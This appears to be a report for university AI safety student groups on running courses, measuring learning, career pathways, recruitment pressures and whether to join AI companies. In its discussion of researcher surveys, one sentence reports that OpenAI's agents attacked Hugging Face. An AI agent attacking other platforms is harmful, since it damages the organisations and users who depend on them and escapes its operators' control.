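BlueDot made 342 offers for its 2022 alignment course and later traced participants' careers. At the time, though, it barely knew who was attending, because facilitators mostly didn't fill in the optional attendance form after each session. Participants got a list of readings, and discussion plans consisted of a few open questions. Two staff members spent two weeks judging applications, and one of them then spent three months working full-time on logistics.

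BlueDot has since automated most of this. Participants log in to join a session, which records their attendance, and they tick off and comment on each reading. Software sorts applications against set criteria, finds out when people are free, forms the cohorts and lets participants switch between them. A course's logistics now take about a fifth of one person's time. Staff can use the time saved to improve lessons and help the most engaged participants.

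BlueDot also uses attendance records to break up cohorts that have become too small and move their members to fuller ones. This keeps the discussion going, but in June 2024 some participants and facilitators found it frustrating to lose their group or their usual meeting time. In one case BlueDot gave little warning and didn't offer the group a chance to continue, which Jones called a likely mistake.

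In March 2024, BlueDot tried automatically removing course participants who missed two sessions in a row. Because of a software error, the system also told some people in good standing that they were off the course, and staff had to sort out the confusion. Jones saw no clear benefit for attendance, though the error may have hidden one. An organiser with 12 students can instead message anyone who misses a meeting, and might also learn why they stopped coming.

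BlueDot also tried teaching in person in 2026. Its *Context Week* brought 24 people to Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September, some exploring AI safety and others already working in it. They read original sources on AI's capabilities and risks, debated from positions the organisers had assigned, compared strategies, and wrote memos about their career options, on which they got feedback. Having people argue for views they may not hold is a good way to find out whether they understand those views, and a student group could run the same kind of debate in a single evening. Context Week had too few participants, with too varied experience, to show whether four intensive days teach a beginner more than five weekly sessions. BlueDot called it an experiment that had concluded.

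### What participants learn

BlueDot's June 2024 review covers participant satisfaction more than anything else. Participants rated nearly all the sessions' materials highly and said discussions helped them understand the readings, meet people and keep up with the work.

BlueDot assessed knowledge less formally, by interviewing participants and looking at exercises and projects. Most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. Jones concluded that participants picked up knowledge very well. He was less impressed with their skills, and thought most had gone from "poor" to "okay" at telling good research ideas from bad ones. But participants marked their own comprehension exercises, and BlueDot did not compare their answers with what they had known before the course.

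No published study has turned up that tests students' knowledge before and after an introductory course on AI risk, so the nearest evidence comes from courses on AI in general. *The World of AI* (2025) assessed 168 first-year engineering students before and after one such course. Their average score on questions about responsibility and safeguards, including bias in hiring and fairness in city planning, rose from 5.9 to 8.5. Testing students gives better evidence than asking them whether they feel they learned something. But the study doesn't show how much they would have learned elsewhere, and students who can spot a biased dataset may still know nothing about loss of control.

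Many evaluations measure how much participants think they know. In *We Are AI* (2025), people who took a public course on responsible AI rated their own understanding at about 4 out of 10 beforehand and about 6 afterwards. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) found that 11 students became more confident about checking add-ons for AI agents, and their average rating on one item rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5. The paper describes this as a gain in confidence rather than measured learning, a distinction that also applies to courses on AI risk.

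A student group could run a better test without much work. At the first meeting, it could ask everyone to explain in writing how an AI system might escape human control and to give the best objection they know. It could ask the same questions at the last meeting, then have someone mark all the answers without knowing which came first.

The group would also have to account for people who leave, because the average score rises when weaker students drop out. Suppose 12 students average 4 out of 10 at the start, and the six who finish average 7 at the end. If those six had averaged 5 at the start, they gained two points, not the three suggested by comparing the two group averages. The group should therefore compare each finisher's score with their own earlier score, and try to get answers from those who left as well.

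High ratings and good test scores don't show what participants did, so the group running the course has to record that separately. A finished project shows that someone did some work during the course. To find out whether participants did anything later, the group has to contact them again after several months, including those who dropped out early.

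## From the course to research, policy work and jobs

Lucy and Josh know of about seven former members of their group at the University of British Columbia who now work in AI safety, and several more who are applying for internships, training or junior jobs. Josh expected more students to follow up on their interest, given how much they had shown.

### Why graduates stop

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has long struggled to get course graduates into meaningful research unless they join its organising team. Most graduates aren't yet good enough for full-time fellowships such as MATS. Few professors at the university work on AI safety, so a graduate can't simply ask to join a laboratory there, as a robotics student might.

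SPAR, which Georgia Tech's organisers helped to build, accepts less experienced people, but Yixiong and Parv found that it quickly filled up. An organiser at the University of Chicago replied that even an impressive first-year student with no research experience had a fairly low chance of getting in.

Georgia Tech's organisers aren't sure that the lack of an obvious next step after the course is a problem worth solving. Anyone who contributes to AI safety will eventually have to act without being told what to do, so the lack of a next step may select for initiative. It probably also selects for people with free time and connections. A group can at least make sure that every graduate of the course knows the options.

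### One-to-ones

Georgia Tech's organisers think students rarely change their career plans just from reading blogs and listening to speakers. In a one-to-one, a private conversation about ideas or career plans, an organiser can find out what a student believes and what is holding them back. One graduate may doubt that AI could escape human control, while another may accept the argument but not know which programme to apply for.

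The group's best-known cases began differently. Parv became an organiser after a dinner with Yixiong, then did the Astra Fellowship, a full-time programme at Constellation, before joining METR. The two of them started by asking Glenn Matlin, the doctoral student, about his research, and kept talking to him afterwards. Matlin is now in an extension of MATS and is starting an organisation that will trace the personas of language models to their training data. He could already do research when they met him, so the conversations only had to help him find a new direction, whereas a second-year undergraduate who can't yet run an experiment will need more help.

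A one-to-one is most useful when it ends with a specific suggestion. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes several people whose careers she admires. Catherine applied for a summer fellowship called ERA after someone in Oxford's effective altruism group told them to, then did GovAI's fellowship and applied to Open Philanthropy. Adam joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students and met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at one of their retreats. He then did MATS at Redwood Research, where he now works. Bergal works for Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the programmes in these stories. Her examples are good evidence that an introduction can matter, but because she chose people who had succeeded, they don't show how often it does.

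Organisers can also give bad advice. *One on ones*, a guide for effective altruism groups, warns that suggesting an unsuitable career may cause harm, and advises organisers who aren't sure they are ready for these conversations to seek help first. An undergraduate organiser can usually avoid giving bad advice by asking questions, describing the options and introducing the student to someone who does the job.

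### Student research projects and self-study

Groups have little trouble finding students who want to do research. When Georgia Tech's group asked for researchers in April 2025, more than 30 people replied. Getting projects finished is much harder. In one scheme, the organisers supplied ideas, sorted people into teams and mentored the teams themselves. They expect only two of six projects to produce something publishable, and both took far longer than they should have. Both participants and organisers said they had lacked time. The organisers also noticed that students could easily sign up and then do little, so the scheme didn't select the best people.

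Two out of six isn't necessarily a bad result for beginners, who can learn a lot from a project that fails. But past publications were the most consistent predictor of how mentors at MATS rated their fellows, so a student who wants a fellowship has good reason to prefer a small project they can finish.

The University of Chicago's group also has experienced organisers manage the research. They usually still need an outside mentor, but not much of the mentor's time. The Chicago organiser sees great value in giving very junior students their first experience of research. Georgia Tech's organisers are less convinced, because more than 95% of the new undergraduates who want to do research with them have already had some exposure to it. They think a first publication on AI safety makes more difference. Each view may be right for the students its group attracts.

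Doctoral students can provide some of the supervision that professors don't. Matlin has recruited many undergraduates from the group for his own projects, and Georgia Tech quotes him comparing the group to "a third lab". This has an advantage over projects that organisers invent for students, because Matlin needs the work done and will notice if it stops.

Georgia Tech's organisers have had less success with formats that leave students to organise themselves. They asked course graduates to pick a few mentors from SPAR's list of projects, propose ideas and spend one or two weeks on them. They also offered to help the graduates approach outside mentors. None went on to pursue a project independently.

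The group's self-study cohorts used material from ARENA, a training programme for people who want to become research engineers in AI safety. Most of the first eight members planned to work in the field full-time, but attendance at the online meetings was already poor. Participants got mentoring only when they asked for it, and the organisers blame this lack of contact for only two of about 40 still working with the group. That count leaves out anyone who used what they learned elsewhere.

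The short workshops that replaced the cohorts require much less effort from everyone. A two-hour session on AI security drew 22 course participants. The organisers say that such workshops achieve similar outcomes for motivated people with far fewer resources, though the cohorts' results set a low standard. A reading group for graduate students, with an average attendance of about eight, led to one research project, which is a reasonable result for a weekly discussion that needs no mentor.

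MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) gives graduates of its introductory course a definite next step, which is to apply for membership. The application takes about an hour and has technical and non-technical parts. Members need to have completed the course or have equivalent experience. Any group could copy this, but membership has to lead to something, such as a project or regular contact with researchers.

### Copying a selective career club

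Some organisers think AI safety groups should attract ambitious students by offering them a better career. Their model is Machine Learning at Berkeley, a club whose 50 or so members spent 15 hours a week on courses and projects. Nobody was paid, including the organisers, and the club accepted only about 7% of applicants. Members joined to work with other capable students on projects that often became published papers. An AI safety group could do the same with safety research, making the projects the main attraction and using discussions of catastrophic risk to support them. Organisers at the University of Southern California tried a course full of technical projects, which attracted 30 students with strong backgrounds in machine learning in its first semester.

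The objection to such a club is that it also attracts people who only want the credential. Oxford's organisers ran a similar research programme but put an introductory course before it, because so many machine learning students wanted research experience that the organisers couldn't otherwise have easily told who cared about safety. They worried about spending effort training people who would go on to make AI more powerful. Supporters of the career-club model suggested starting with a technical training programme, so that organisers could get to know people before offering them a project. They also thought that friends, and dinners with safety researchers, would influence students' attitudes.

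Nobody has compared the two approaches. Berkeley's club chose its members from a very large pool of applicants, so another university might copy its methods and get much weaker results. But expecting 15 hours a week addresses the main problem with Georgia Tech's projects, where people signed up easily and then ran out of time. A group could keep the introductory course as the way in and ask anyone who wants a project to complete a small task first, such as reproducing part of a published result, so that students show some commitment before taking up a mentor's time.

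### What SPAR adds

SPAR mainly provides mentors, whom most universities lack. Its spring 2026 round ran for three months and offered more than 130 projects on technical safety, governance, security and, for the first time, biosecurity. According to SPAR, mentors came from organisations such as Google DeepMind, the RAND Corporation and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants work remotely, usually for 5 to 20 hours a week, so students can take part while at university. SPAR doesn't require research experience, and many successful participants had none.

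Applicants choose particular projects and each mentor decides whom to take, so the odds vary widely. In autumn 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting a place, compared with 20% for those who applied to three to five and 33% for those who applied to six to ten. People who applied to more projects may also have been stronger applicants, which would explain some of the difference. Still, mentors judge each application separately, so an organiser can reasonably advise students to apply widely and to include less famous mentors. The odds are probably worse now because far more people apply.

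SPAR also explains how to become a stronger applicant. It suggests that technical students work through ARENA's material and try to replicate a published paper. Policy students need good writing samples, which they can produce by writing ordinary class essays on AI policy topics. This advice is useful for a group whose members have just been rejected, because members can follow it without a mentor.

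Kairos also arranges one-to-one meetings with SPAR participants to connect them with opportunities, and holds a Demo Day with judges. It plans to hire research managers to help less experienced mentors, and to follow up more with participants after their projects.

### Workshops

The Global Challenges Project, which Kairos took over, runs three-day workshops where students discuss AI safety and biosecurity. It has held them in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley. Each typically has 20 to 35 participants, who pay $35 for meals and accommodation, according to the Global Challenges Project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*. Some can get help with travel. In the 2025 programme, the Global Challenges Project (2024) offered this help to people from the Americas for the Boston workshops and to people from Europe, Africa and Oceania for the Oxford workshops.

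Three days is too short for students to produce research. Bergal suspects that events like these work because people who have been following the subject online, in a detached way, meet others at the same stage and start to take a career change seriously. She calls this speculation, but it fits the experience of Georgia Tech's organisers, who find that people need frequent contact before they consider changing careers. Her explanation also suggests that groups should send people who already understand the arguments but are undecided about what to do.

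When Kairos took over the workshops, it reported that they cost about as much per participant as SPAR and that their effect on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. That range is wide enough to include workshops with a fifth of SPAR's effect, in which case the same money would do five times as much good in SPAR. Kairos has since become more enthusiastic about workshops but hasn't published figures that would narrow the range.

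### Full-time fellowships and policy work

After SPAR or a similar project, people who want to do research usually apply for a full-time fellowship. These programmes have grown quickly. Kairos and Constellation's *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* counts more than 20 research fellowships and forecasts that they will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. But this total includes people in part-time programmes, and SPAR alone probably accounts for about 900. Someone who does SPAR in the spring and MATS in the summer may also be counted twice.

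*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have written about hiring, reports that many of the best fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its author's own unpublished research. The review also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. One reason is that junior researchers need supervision, and experienced researchers who can provide it are scarce. Employers therefore look for people who can already work independently, and even a student who gets a fellowship may struggle to find a job.

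Many policy jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. Applicants also often need experience inside government, such as an internship. Organisers should raise these requirements early, since a foreign student in the United States could otherwise spend a year preparing for a government job they can't hold. *Talent Constraints* estimates that 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy work.

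In 2024-25, Georgia Tech's student group answered two US government requests for public comments on national AI plans. About 12 selected members wrote the responses over roughly three weeks. Policy students and faculty worked directly with the group for the first time, and the team later became its governance working group. Yixiong and Parv think this way of involving people takes few resources. It suits beginners better than an open-ended research project, because the government sets the question and the deadline, and each participant ends up with a document to show.

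### Passing on names

Programmes turn away many suitable people and could do more to keep them in the field. *Talent Constraints* suggests listing similar programmes in rejection emails and telling applicants who narrowly missed a place that they met the standard. Another programme could then let those applicants skip its first round. The first two suggestions would take almost no money or effort.

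Passing applicants' details between organisations is slower than it should be. Akshyae (2026), who directs Frame, a fellowship for people who communicate about AI, describes trying to recruit for it in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI safety please*. Other organisations had applicants who had agreed to share their details, but Frame had to go through several steps to get the right names. The applicants then had to answer many of the same questions again on Frame's form. Akshyae built a prototype of a shared system over a weekend, and Kairos replied that it was already testing something very similar.

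That system is Talent Commons, Kairos's shared database. It lists people who have taken part in programmes or applied for jobs and have agreed to be included. Programmes such as MATS, GovAI and the Horizon fellowship, which places people in US policy, could use it to find candidates whom another programme had already trained or assessed. People in the database can see everything on their profile, add to it, or withdraw at any time. In autumn 2026, Kairos was testing the database with several American organisations and expected to expand it soon. Kairos hopes that employers will use it by default, and that programmes will eventually share a single application form and use the records to track their own effects.

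Talent Commons could help students who don't know anyone in the field, but it could also spread a mistaken judgement about an applicant. If one programme records a poor assessment and five others read it, those five no longer judge the applicant independently. Being able to see their profile helps applicants, but a 20-year-old may hesitate to dispute a comment by someone who might later hire them. Programmes could avoid much of this by sharing recommendations and examples of work but not low scores or reasons for rejection. Consent also means less if a shared database becomes the normal way to get hired, because candidates who leave it would lose opportunities.

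### How quickly people reach useful work

Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now begin contributing within five to nine months, instead of one to three years. This matters for student outreach because many people in the field expect very powerful AI within a few years. They may prefer to recruit experienced professionals if students need three years to become useful. Kairos considered redirecting much of its work for this reason, but has now decided to do more for student groups, partly because of the new estimate.

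Kairos says it reassessed the question using several lines of evidence, but describes only one. Its staff looked at what the participants they considered most promising had done recently, and noticed that many were moving into the field unusually fast. They think the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to leave well-paid jobs or drop out of university. Kairos hasn't published how many people were involved, how long each took or what it counted as the start of useful work.

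Including recent participants can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose half of a group needs six months to find useful work and the other half needs two years. A year after the programme, only the faster half will have found it, so every recorded time will be six months. Kairos may have allowed for this, but it doesn't say so in its published account. It also has an interest in reporting quick results, because they strengthen the case for funding its programmes.

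The Chicago organiser's estimate is much longer. They thought a first research experience might save a very junior student about a year, but that reaching an organisation that does good research would still probably take at least three years. They admitted to a bias, since they think powerful AI is further away than most organisers do. Both estimates could be right, because they concern different people. The top tenth of SPAR's participants may include doctoral students and professionals who already have most of the skills they need, while the Chicago organiser had in mind first-year students with no research experience. The longer estimate is the better one for a student group to use when planning for most of its undergraduates.

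*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises groups to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two to three years. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce mentoring.

### Researchers or generalists

Kairos also judged in 2026 that the field is shorter of generalists than of researchers, which affects what work students should prepare for. Generalists here include managers, recruiters, grantmakers and founders. In their April article, Kairos and Constellation counted about seven fellowships for people outside research, with around 300 places in 2026, compared with 2,000 or more places for researchers. Some of those seven train journalists or policy staff, so even fewer prepare people to run programmes.

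They also reported that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people with the necessary commitment, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. If that is right, a new researcher is more likely than a new generalist to displace an equally good candidate. The figures come from the two organisations' own experience and anecdotes, supplemented by conversations with about 30 senior people in the field. The two organisations don't name the employers, and those hiring researchers weren't always the same as those hiring for other posts.

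Kairos and Constellation had a reason to make this case, because the same article announced their Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. They claimed only that good generalists are harder to find than good researchers, not that they do more good. *Talent Constraints* partly supports them. It found that organisations struggle to fill operational jobs, especially senior ones, and often have to choose between committed beginners and experienced managers who don't share their aims. But it relied on a few sources, many of which have their own programmes to promote, and its author was new to the field. Kairos's co-director was also one of the people who commented on the draft.

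If the shortage is mainly of senior managers, training students will take years to relieve it. Employers could also recruit from other fields. One reader of *Talent Constraints* objected to its claim that almost no candidates outside AI safety have field-building experience, pointing out that the environmental and labour movements have done this kind of work for decades.

Some people trying to enter the field see no sign of a talent shortage. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) is by a freelance web designer who spent six months preparing to move into AI safety. The designer took courses, went to conferences, and redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website for free. People kept saying that these skills were needed, but by June the designer had some promising leads and no paid contract. A commenter concluded that the field has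 too many applicants and too little money. One case can't settle the matter, and web design may not be among the skills employers find hardest to hire. Still, students who hear that the field badly needs generalists should also know that a general willingness to help may not lead to a job.

Running a student group is one of the few ways students can get relevant experience. Kairos and Constellation describe it as the typical route into field-building, but they think it leads to only five to ten such hires a year, including field-building places on the Astra Fellowship. Most organisers still intend to become researchers, partly because technical jobs tend to pay more. A group can help those who would rather manage projects by putting them in sole charge of a substantial one, such as a retreat or a term's courses, and keeping a record of how it went. Employers can then check what they have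 done, such as organising a workshop for 30 people.

The Generator Residency will be a better test of the argument. Its first round ended in August 2026, and the organisers hope that most residents who want jobs will have full-time ones within a year. If good residents are still looking for work in August 2027, employers probably need something other than more junior generalists.

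## Avoiding pressure, one-sided teaching and rash career moves

A student who goes from an introductory course to a job in AI safety may change their friends, their degree and their choice of first employer, often on the advice of people who want them to join the field. Critics, some of them inside the field, say that the teaching is one-sided, groups pressure their members, students make hasty decisions, and recruits end up helping to build the systems that worried them.

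### Teaching only one side

Most AI researchers don't name extinction as their greatest worry about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently published AI papers. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). Overall, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or matched the risks. These results might surprise a student who has just spent eight weeks studying loss of control.

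However, respondents could give only one worry, so 3% is not the share of researchers who take extinction seriously. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, more than half of respondents called alignment very important or one of the most important problems in the field. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust that survey, partly because an organisation focused on existential risk ran it and asked researchers to put a probability on extinction. But their own survey, run in the summer of 2024, had a response rate of 7.6%. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes a surge in public attention to AI risk in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A facilitator who quotes only one of these surveys will mislead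 people. It would be better to give students both sets of questions without the results and have them guess how researchers answered.

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors make a broader criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and argue that its community-building and its research reinforce each other. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and chooses a career accordingly. A real student in this position risks counting the same opinion several times, because the readings, forecasts and careers advice may agree only because people from one community wrote them.

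According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, people at two early institutes wrote most of the influential first articles on AI risk, although only a minority of the institutes' members had a background in technical AI research. Campos and Schiff also describe the field's close relationship with major donors and the criticism that it is a "near-monoculture". They add that some of the harms the field wants to prevent may appear only in the future, which limits what people can learn about whether its strategies work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working in their own intellectual community, AI safety researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

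None of this shows that the concern is mistaken, since an argument can be right whoever funded it. The concern has spread well beyond its original circle. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents in autumn 2026. But a syllabus can be narrow even if the concern is widespread, and replacing forum posts with mainstream computer science papers wouldn't make it neutral either. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf's argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in such papers.

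Ahmed also thinks that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency. In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she traces much of this to an American fear that China will build AGI first. Bengio shares most of the field's fears about AI, but he too rejects the argument that the United States must win this race. A course that presents the race as fact therefore takes sides in a dispute within the field, which would make a good topic for a debate.

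A course on catastrophic risk doesn't have to give every view equal time, but it should tell students who disagrees and why before they start planning careers around the risk. MIT AI Alignment's syllabus has no week devoted to the case for doubting the danger, and BlueDot's strategy course reaches objections in the fourth of its five units. A group could cover objections in the second or third week instead.

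Organisers should also be open about what they mean by AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and shows that it conflicts with the way many people in the field talk. On that definition, someone who studies biased hiring software works on AI safety. A group that covers only catastrophes can say so, and add that others use the term more broadly.

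### Friends, status and money

A group can put pressure on a student without anyone meaning to. A first-year student may get free dinners, older friends, a place on a retreat and introductions to researchers they admire. The student can see that the organisers give more of these to people who seem promising. A student who begins to doubt the arguments could lose friends as well as opportunities by saying so.

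The social side of this work is probably also part of what makes it effective, as Bergal and the organisers at Georgia Tech believe. Company may be a great help to someone who already wanted to change direction, but someone who is unsure may find it hard to tell whether the arguments or the friendships persuaded them.

People who work in the field recognise the problem in themselves. In 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Commenters on his post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked whether people in jobs like his should own shares in the company. One recalled the argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably distorts judgement more than owning shares does. An Anthropic employee thought shares had very little effect on their own decisions, but listed other pressures,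 including their social environment, a stable high-status job and not wanting to hurt people's feelings.

Zarkesh (2026) describes something similar in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left in 2026, then had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company and was surprised by how much his perspective shifted. These accounts come from professionals, so they are only indirect evidence about students. But a 19-year-old who met most of their friends through a group probably has fewer people to test their doubts on.

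Some critics compare field-building to a pyramid scheme. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* describes the reasoning that invites the comparison, which is that newcomers double their impact by bringing in two people like themselves. The post notes that if everybody did this, nobody would do the actual work. The comparison is unfair to the field as a whole, because most organisers intend to do research themselves. It is a fairer criticism of a group that offers its members nothing to do except recruit.

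An organiser who disagrees with Kairos may hesitate to say so for fear of losing the group's funding and harming their own career, even if Kairos would never hold the disagreement against them. Members may likewise hesitate to confide in an organiser who also picks the next leaders. The simplest remedy is for careers advice to come from someone else, such as a professor, a university careers adviser or an organiser from another group.

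Students may also find the subject frightening. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. A student who hears this from experts and can do little about it may be in a worse position than they are. Facilitators aren't counsellors, but they can direct students to the university's counselling service and treat it as normal for members to take a term off. They shouldn't tell anxious people that the remedy is to work harder on AI safety.

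### Leaving university or a job

Kairos reports that many more people are making "highly risky lateral moves" into AI safety. Some have dropped out of university to work on the problem directly, and others have left well-paid jobs to learn the necessary skills. Kairos gives no figures and doesn't say how these people fared.

The best argument for leaving university early is that a degree may take too long. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any person could exist within the next couple of years. If he is right, a first-year student who waits to graduate may start work after the most important decisions have been made. A student who already has a good full-time offer, enough savings and a guaranteed right to return to university could reasonably take the job.

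Most students who consider leaving don't have such an offer, and the successes they hear about are a poor guide to their chances. Kairos's estimate of five to nine months covers only its most promising participants. Someone who dropped out and is still looking for work would not be among the roughly 80 past participants it found in full-time jobs, and is also less likely to be invited to speak to a student group.

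SPAR's latest round had roughly one place for every ten applications, and MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026. A student with those odds would have about a 15% chance of getting into at least one programme if the two decisions were unrelated. The true figure is probably lower for an average applicant, because the programmes look for similar things and often accept the same people. A strong applicant has better odds, but neither programme is a permanent job.

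Staying in school also takes less time away from AI safety work than it first appears. A student one year from graduation who spends 15 hours a week on a SPAR project is already doing more than a third of a full-time week, so staying means giving up the rest of one year's work. Leaving may rule out policy jobs that require a degree, and a foreign student may lose the right to remain in the country. Those losses could last a long time if powerful AI arrives later than the student expected.

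A sensible rule for organisers is never to encourage a student to leave university before they have a written offer. Even then, the student should ask for a leave of absence instead of withdrawing, and find out how long the university will hold their place. They should also talk to someone who gains nothing from the decision. People thinking of leaving a job to study full-time should be similarly careful, because they would be giving up a salary without an offer.

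Kairos could find out how risky these moves are by contacting everyone who told it they had left university or a job. A year later, it could report how many had paid work in the field, how many had gone back and how many regretted leaving. It would need to include the people who stopped answering its emails, since they are the most likely to have struggled.

### Whether to work at an AI company

The imaginary student in Ahmed's paper ends up building large language models at a technology company and reading about safety in their spare time. Similarly, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first institutes to study AI risk, introduced DeepMind's founders to the man who became its first investor. A student group that sends its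 best members to such companies might therefore speed up development of the technology it warns about.

Bengio put this objection to the companies' staff in October 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he argues that safety work inside the companies doesn't slow a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledges that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. He has an interest in where they go, because he wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, which makes it a realistic alternative for some employees.

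*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic about what a new employee can achieve. It argues that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. Even a researcher who makes an important discovery might have signed an agreement not to share it outside the company.

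The most detailed case for considering these jobs is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024). The article recommends considering safety research, security and some policy roles, because people in those roles can use the strongest models and work with those who decide how to release them. A careful company can also influence its rivals. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same case to Nolan, saying the company has tried to create a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful.

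But 80,000 Hours also says that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI development, and it advises against taking such jobs, with some exceptions. It can be hard to tell which jobs these are. For example, training models on human feedback made them easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours doesn't accept the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A company hires the person it expects to do the work best, so turning down a harmful job probably makes some difference.

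People who have worked at Anthropic disagree about what working there achieves. Carlsmith joined even though he thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Zarkesh thinks the wish to do good can lead people astray, because employees who believe their company is more responsible than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people might replace them if they stopped. He left for METR because he thinks independent organisations need to check what AI companies do.

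These people agree about many of the dangers but mainly disagree about whether careful employees can change what a company does while it competes with others. Coxon's resignation is a partial test of this. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. So people there can criticise the race openly and keep their jobs, but that doesn't show that they can slow it.

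New graduates have an additional reason to be careful about joining an AI company, because a first employer can shape their beliefs. 80,000 Hours points out that people in junior roles have little direct impact, so what they learn often matters more. An AI company is one of the best places to learn how the technology works, but high pay can make it hard to leave. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers at about $550,000 a year. Carlsmith tries to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares lost value. A student could do the same, and write down before joining what would make them resign.

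When student groups count placements, they should record the role as well as the employer, and they shouldn't treat all jobs at AI companies as successes or all of them as betrayals. Kairos says its roughly 80 past participants work at organisations that meet a fairly high standard of commitment to AI safety or policy, but it doesn't say how many are at AI companies. Someone who agrees with Bengio and someone who agrees with 80,000 Hours could judge the same total very differently.

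### Safeguards, and how far anyone has tested them

Organisers have tried versions of some of the safeguards below, but the results don't show whether they work.

| Safeguard | How a group could do it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose funders | Say at the first meeting who pays for the food and the course, including the funder behind any intermediary | Recommended only |
| Assign critics | Ask one student a week to prepare the best case against the reading, and invite an outside sceptic each term | BlueDot assigned debating positions at its Context Week but published no measure of the effect |
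| Separate advice from recruitment | Have careers advice come from someone who doesn't choose organisers or fellows | Kairos lets grant applicants refuse to share their data for recruitment; the wider separation is only recommended |
| Give the odds | Print the last round's numbers of applicants and places on the form | MATS publishes its numbers; the effect on applicants is unknown |

The closest thing to a test of assigning critics is the Harvard book talk that Kestin and Soares studied. The audience's estimates of the danger rose despite Kestin's counterarguments, though nobody can tell how much they would have risen without them. A few objections at the end of a persuasive evening may not be enough to balance it. A critic who has read the syllabus and comes to several meetings would have a better chance of doing so.

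A group may need to explain its funding for the disclosure to be useful. "Kairos paid for the pizza" means little to a newcomer, who should also hear that Coefficient Giving funds Kairos and wants more people to work on AI risk. Some students will trust the group less once they know this, which is fair, and it's better for them to learn it at the first dinner than after a year of friendship.

Telling applicants the odds of admission would be the easiest safeguard to test, because SPAR has thousands of applicants. SPAR could show its latest admission rate to a random half of them and ask everyone three months later whether they had kept their degree, job or other plans open. A single student group has too few applicants to detect anything but a very large effect, but it can still publish its admission rate, because applicants need it to decide what they are willing to give up.

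## Following participants into careers, and what each one cost

Most programmes that publish evidence about careers list everyone who took part, find out a year or more later where those people work, and count the ones in relevant jobs. If they know what the programme cost, they divide that by the count to get a cost per placement. A volunteer with a list of names and access to LinkedIn can do much of this. But two careful people using the same list can get very different answers, because they have to decide what counts as a placement, which participants to include, what to assume about people who didn't reply, and which costs to count.

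### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot has published an unusually detailed study of this kind on its 2022 online alignment course. It received 450 applications and offered 342 places. It estimated from the CVs, experience and career plans of those 342 people that 18 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it surveyed them and searched each person's online profiles and writing for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full-time. That is 36% of the 342, though BlueDot reports it as 37%.

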